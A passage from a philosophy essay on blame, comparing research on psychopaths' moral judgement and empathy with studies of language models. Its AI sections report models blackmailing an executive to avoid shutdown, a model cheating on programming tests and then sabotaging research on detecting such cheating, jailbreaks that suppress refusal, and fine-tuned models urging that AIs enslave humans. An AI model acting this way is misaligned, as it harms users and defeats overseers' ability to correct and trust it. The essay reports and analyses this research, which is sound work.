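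Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies posed moral dilemmas, while others asked people to rank the considerations that bear on a case, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and scored them higher for favoring general principles over self-interest. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral answers was 0.14. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the more psychopathic half has about a 54% chance of also being in the half with the more unusual answers, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

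Even this may be too high, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The dilemmas also may not measure a defect. Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice of treating a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as the psychopathic answer, but someone might give that answer out of concern for the five.

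They did find a stronger connection, of −0.26, when people rated which concerns matter to their moral judgements. Those with more psychopathic traits gave less importance to harm. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harms more permissible than other offenders did. Nobody intends the harm in an accident, so the main thing left to object to is the victim's suffering. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits were more closely connected with judgements about frightening someone than with those about physical injury. The connection seemed to depend partly on how people thought a frightening remark would make them feel. If that is right, a psychopath at the lender might have more trouble seeing what is wrong with frightening customers than with hitting them.

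Psychopaths do seem to understand some moral ideas, however. In *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, Dolan (2025) describes research in which people with more psychopathic traits recognised unfair behaviour but were less willing to punish it, especially when they would lose something by doing so. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, who interviewed psychopathic patients in a secure hospital, described a morality of fairness and rights that did not grow out of empathy.

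### Whether they lack empathy

Baxter's view and many others depend on psychopaths having an emotional deficit, usually a lack of empathy. This deficit has long seemed too obvious to need much checking. In 2025 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues published a systematic review of 66 studies, covering 5,711 people assessed with the checklist. Some studies used questionnaires about empathy, and others asked people to recognise emotions in faces or videos. According to Palo Alto University's summary, only 182 of the 1,672 results reported in the studies, about 11%, were statistically significant.

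Counting results is a crude method, because a small study can miss a real difference and one study may report dozens of overlapping results. Larsen and colleagues thought too many numbers were missing to combine the studies properly. If there were no differences, about 5% of results would still be significant by chance, so 11% is more than chance alone would produce. But the studies with more statistical power had a higher share of null results, and a small real effect would normally give them a lower share.

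The tests may be at fault. A manipulative person can claim on a questionnaire that he feels sorry for people, and he can recognise a frightened face without caring about the fear. On The Brains Blog, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes an experiment that is harder for participants to fake. He and his collaborators briefly showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured how the words affected their next response, given in under a second. The words triggered a negative reaction in prisoners with low psychopathy scores. This reaction was much weaker or absent in those with high scores, although they reacted normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality.

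Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. The experiment does suggest that they lack something, but it is less clear that they lack appreciation, since someone can react weakly to a word and still understand why it matters. A surgeon may stop flinching at the word "blood" and still know very well why bleeding matters, and a judge who has tried murderers for thirty years might react to "murder" more weakly than a juror.

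### Knowledge, concern or neither

The studies could show that psychopaths lack moral knowledge, that they lack concern, or that on average they lack neither to any great degree, and each finding would have different implications for blame.

If psychopaths don't know that hurting people is wrong, and can't learn it, Wolf and Levy have a strong case for excusing them. Talbert would still blame them, because they know their victims are in pain. The evidence for a general lack of moral knowledge is now weak. Levy's point about the anthropologist shows that the claim that psychopaths lack it is hard to refute, but those who make the claim also need positive evidence, and Blair's twenty patients provide very little.

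If psychopaths have the knowledge and lack the concern, they look like the lender's indifferent manager, whom nearly everyone in the debate is willing to blame. But a lack of concern could itself be an inability. Baxter's psychopath can recite the rule against frightening people and still be unable to see why a stranger's fear should count. A person who could care and doesn't bother would give the same answers on a questionnaire, so researchers can't use the studies described above to distinguish the two. To show an inability, they would need to know how a psychopath behaves when he has every incentive and opportunity to take someone else seriously, and even then he might only be pretending.

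The third possibility deserves more attention from philosophers. If the average person with a diagnosis differs only a little from other offenders in moral judgement and empathy, then for most of them the diagnosis excuses very little. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that offenders' total psychopathy scores had no meaningful connection with their moral decisions, but that separate parts of the score were connected with those decisions in opposite directions. Two men with the same total may therefore have quite different problems, which is another reason to be cautious about averages.

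Present evidence suggests at most that people with psychopathic traits tend to give harm somewhat less importance, apparently more from reduced concern than from ignorance. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports an online study that separated what people accept themselves from what they think society accepts, and both seemed to play a part. Some individuals may come close to the psychopath philosophers describe, but a court or an employer could not identify them by their checklist scores.

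### A language model at the lender

Most of these studies examine how people answer researchers' questions about right and wrong. Answers to such questions are also the easiest thing to examine in an AI system, but they are the least informative.

The lender's program ranks schedules by money recovered, and nobody would ask it for moral opinions. Suppose the lender replaces it with a language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing to produce text. Developers also train language models by optimising a number, which at first measures how well the model predicts the next word and later may measure how highly people rate its answers. But a trained model represents more than that number while it works. For example, representing what upset the writer of a letter of complaint helps the model predict how the letter continues. The model has also processed many advice columns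 and arguments about what people owe each other.

The lender gives the model 500 customer files and asks it for a call schedule that recovers as much money as possible. One file mentions, among the payment dates, that the customer has just come home from hospital after a heart attack. Researchers could then look for three things.

- Stating: if someone asks whether it would be wrong to ring her at dawn, the model says yes and explains why.
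- Raising: the model mentions the heart attack when all it has to do is write the schedule.
- Acting: the model leaves her off the dawn list.

A model can do any of these without the others. It might write a thoughtful paragraph about her health and still schedule her call for six in the morning, or call her at noon without explaining why.

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues argue that most tests of moral competence are too easy because the scenarios contain little except the morally important facts. They compared six leading AI models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on several skills, including picking out the relevant features of a case, judging how much each one matters and noticing what further information is needed. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than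 people on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

This matters for the customer with the heart attack, since real files are full of irrelevant facts. The models in the study also had an easier task than the lender's model would, because the researchers asked them for moral judgements, while the lender's model would have to notice her illness while maximising recoveries. The models date from 2025 or earlier and AI companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the ranking of models against people may well have changed. The criticism of easy tests still applies to any new claim that a model has passed one.

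A good answer might also come from imitation. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing in *Nature* in 2026, call this the facsimile problem. A model may reproduce what people tend to say about a case without responding to what makes the case matter. Levy has the same worry about the prisoners, but with a model, researchers can rerun the case as often as they like with one detail changed. The lender's model is responding to the words if it also spares a customer whose pub quiz team is called the Heart Attacks, and to something closer to the customer's condition if it spares one whose file says only "discharged Tuesday, cardiac ward, no sudden shocks".

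### Mentioning a wrong and doing it anyway

Hua Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose. They built a set of about 14,800 actions, each expressing or going against a value, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The models often picked actions that went against their stated values. However, they were only answering test questions when they picked an action from a list.

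In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study that came closer to testing conduct. It placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where each could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Although nobody had suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models sent the threat after writing in their reasoning that it would be unethical.

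These models raised the moral consideration without being asked, and it didn't stop them. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave few other ways out, and the models have since been superseded, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Some of the models may also have treated the scenario as a story. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably a test, which is not what one would expect if it took the scenario for harmless fiction. Even so, a single run would have been enough to show that a model can write "this is wrong" and carry on.

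The reasons a model gives may not be what cause its behavior, so some researchers study its internal activity. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how several fairly small models handle harmful requests. They found two directions, which are patterns of activity across a model's internal units that researchers can strengthen or weaken while it runs. One was connected with whether a request is harmful and the other with refusing. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made the models treat innocent requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction made them refuse without changing their internal estimate of how harmful the request was.

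So the models do seem to represent harm in a way that can affect what they do. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness and refusal signals can change separately. Some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its own rules, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A model in that state represents a request as harmful and helps anyway. This case has the same structure as that of the indifferent manager, unlike the lender's old program, which had no representation of harm. Véliz would deny that the harm matters to the model whether it refuses or helps, and Semler would ask what else the model can do with the concept.

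A few people have called language models psychopathic because the models talk well about feelings they may not have. The evidence of a gap between saying and doing is in some ways better for models than for psychopaths, because researchers can strengthen or weaken a model's representation of harm and observe what it does, which they cannot do with a prisoner.

### Bad code and broad hostility

Some models do more than ignore a harm. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. The examples contained no insults or opinions about people. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

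The researchers judged about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to be misaligned on eight questions they had selected. It said that AIs should enslave human beings and suggested that a bored user try a large dose of sleeping pills. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in a more capable model. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) got rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

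Betley and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same insecure code, but this time the user said he needed it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the code alone did not cause the hostility. The cause seems to have been what supplying the code implied about the assistant, since someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program without telling him probably doesn't wish him well.

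Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal feature that was much more active in models that had become misaligned after narrow training. They named it the "toxic persona" feature because the ordinary text that activated it most was often quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in a normal model led to malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a single direction from one misaligned model and used it to suppress the bad behaviour in others that had learned it from different data. These results suggest that a model already has something like a representation of a bad character, and that narrow training makes it act as that character more often.

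This looks more like malice than omission. Neither an agent with no variable for people's welfare nor an indifferent one would have a reason to suggest an overdose to someone who is bored, since there is nothing to gain. Under the earlier decision rule, a malicious agent gives distress a negative weight, so the sign of malice would be choosing harm that brings no other benefit.

Two things count against calling it malice outright. Even on the selected questions, about four in five answers were normal, and a spiteful person isn't usually kind to strangers that often. Also, the model may be producing what a villain would say, as a novelist does. The comparison is imperfect, because a novelist doesn't give her villain's advice to a real person who has asked for help, but it does suggest that the hostility is shallow. Wang and colleagues removed it, more easily than most people give up a grudge,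 by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

Talbert would not care how the model came by its hostility, as long as it could judge and endorse what it was doing. He blames Beth for injuring Ann, even though brainwashers gave Beth her values. Watson would ask whether the model can consider its hostile answer, see that it is directed at someone, and stand by it. A model can write a defense of the answer, but it might write an equally good apology if the user objected, so it is hard to say which of the two shows what the model endorses.

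Emergent misalignment also complicates the earlier account of designers, in which a program could harm people because nobody had thought about them. A developer who trains a model on careless code, without considering how this might change the way it treats people, is negligent at worst. Yet the model may behave as though it hated them. Her omission would then have produced something that resembles malice, and customers could easily blame her for a hostility she never felt.

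Anthropic found a similar effect in November 2025 without using any deliberately bad examples. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test report success when the code did not work. As it did, it also became more deceptive in other ways, and when the researchers asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much but mostly did not behave worse elsewhere. As with the class on computer security, the effect of the same conduct depended on whether it counted as a betrayal.

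An AI agent could also do serious harm without anything like hostility, for example by breaking into a company's computers only to find out how a test was scored.

### How people judge machines

Many people are willing to blame a program, though philosophers may doubt that it can be blameworthy. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) described a dilemma in which a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to go ahead with a missile strike on terrorists that would put a child's life at risk. Unlike most researchers, Malle's team let participants say that it made no sense to judge the machine morally, yet 72% were comfortable judging the AI and 51% the drone. Among these people, more than 80% thought that the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three was deciding. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot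 as part of a chain of command that could justify what he did.

Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) asked what such blame depends on. Their 347 participants read about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and the researchers varied the system's sophistication. Participants were willing to blame the system, and blamed it much more if they thought it knew about the risk. They were more inclined to think a sophisticated system knew, and they also tended to blame the human user less as the system became more sophisticated. Schmitz and Bryson's worry about officials who hide behind a program seems justified, at least when the program is sophisticated.

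People also react less strongly to a machine that does wrong. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. César Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) compared reactions to people and machines in dozens of scenarios and concluded that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their results.

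If the lender's program rings customers at dawn, they will probably be less angry, including at the lender, than if a malicious manager had arranged the calls. This makes Bigman's result useful to anyone designing a complaints procedure or instructing a jury. But someone still chose the algorithm, and the women who don't get the job are in the same position whether an algorithm or a person rejected them.

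It is harder to say what the studies contribute to the philosophical question, though they do bear on the concept of blame. If people can blame a machine without feeling that they are misusing the word, then the word's meaning doesn't by itself exclude machines, and a philosopher who thinks it does needs to explain this usage. Kneer and Stuart's participants seem to accept that a system would be at fault for running a risk if it knew about the risk. Wallace and Talbert could each agree with something like that, though they would disagree about what other capacities the system would need.

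But the participants read only a paragraph about the system, so they could not find out whether it knew anything. They assumed the rest, much as Knobe's participants did with his chairman. Their answers might change if they saw the code or used such a system for a year. Strawson thought that resentment should give way when we learn that we cannot demand regard from its target, so a first reaction to a short story is a poor guide to whether resentment is appropriate. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children and hanged some of them in front of a crowd. The crowd's indignation may have been sincere, but it is not evidence of what the pigs understood.
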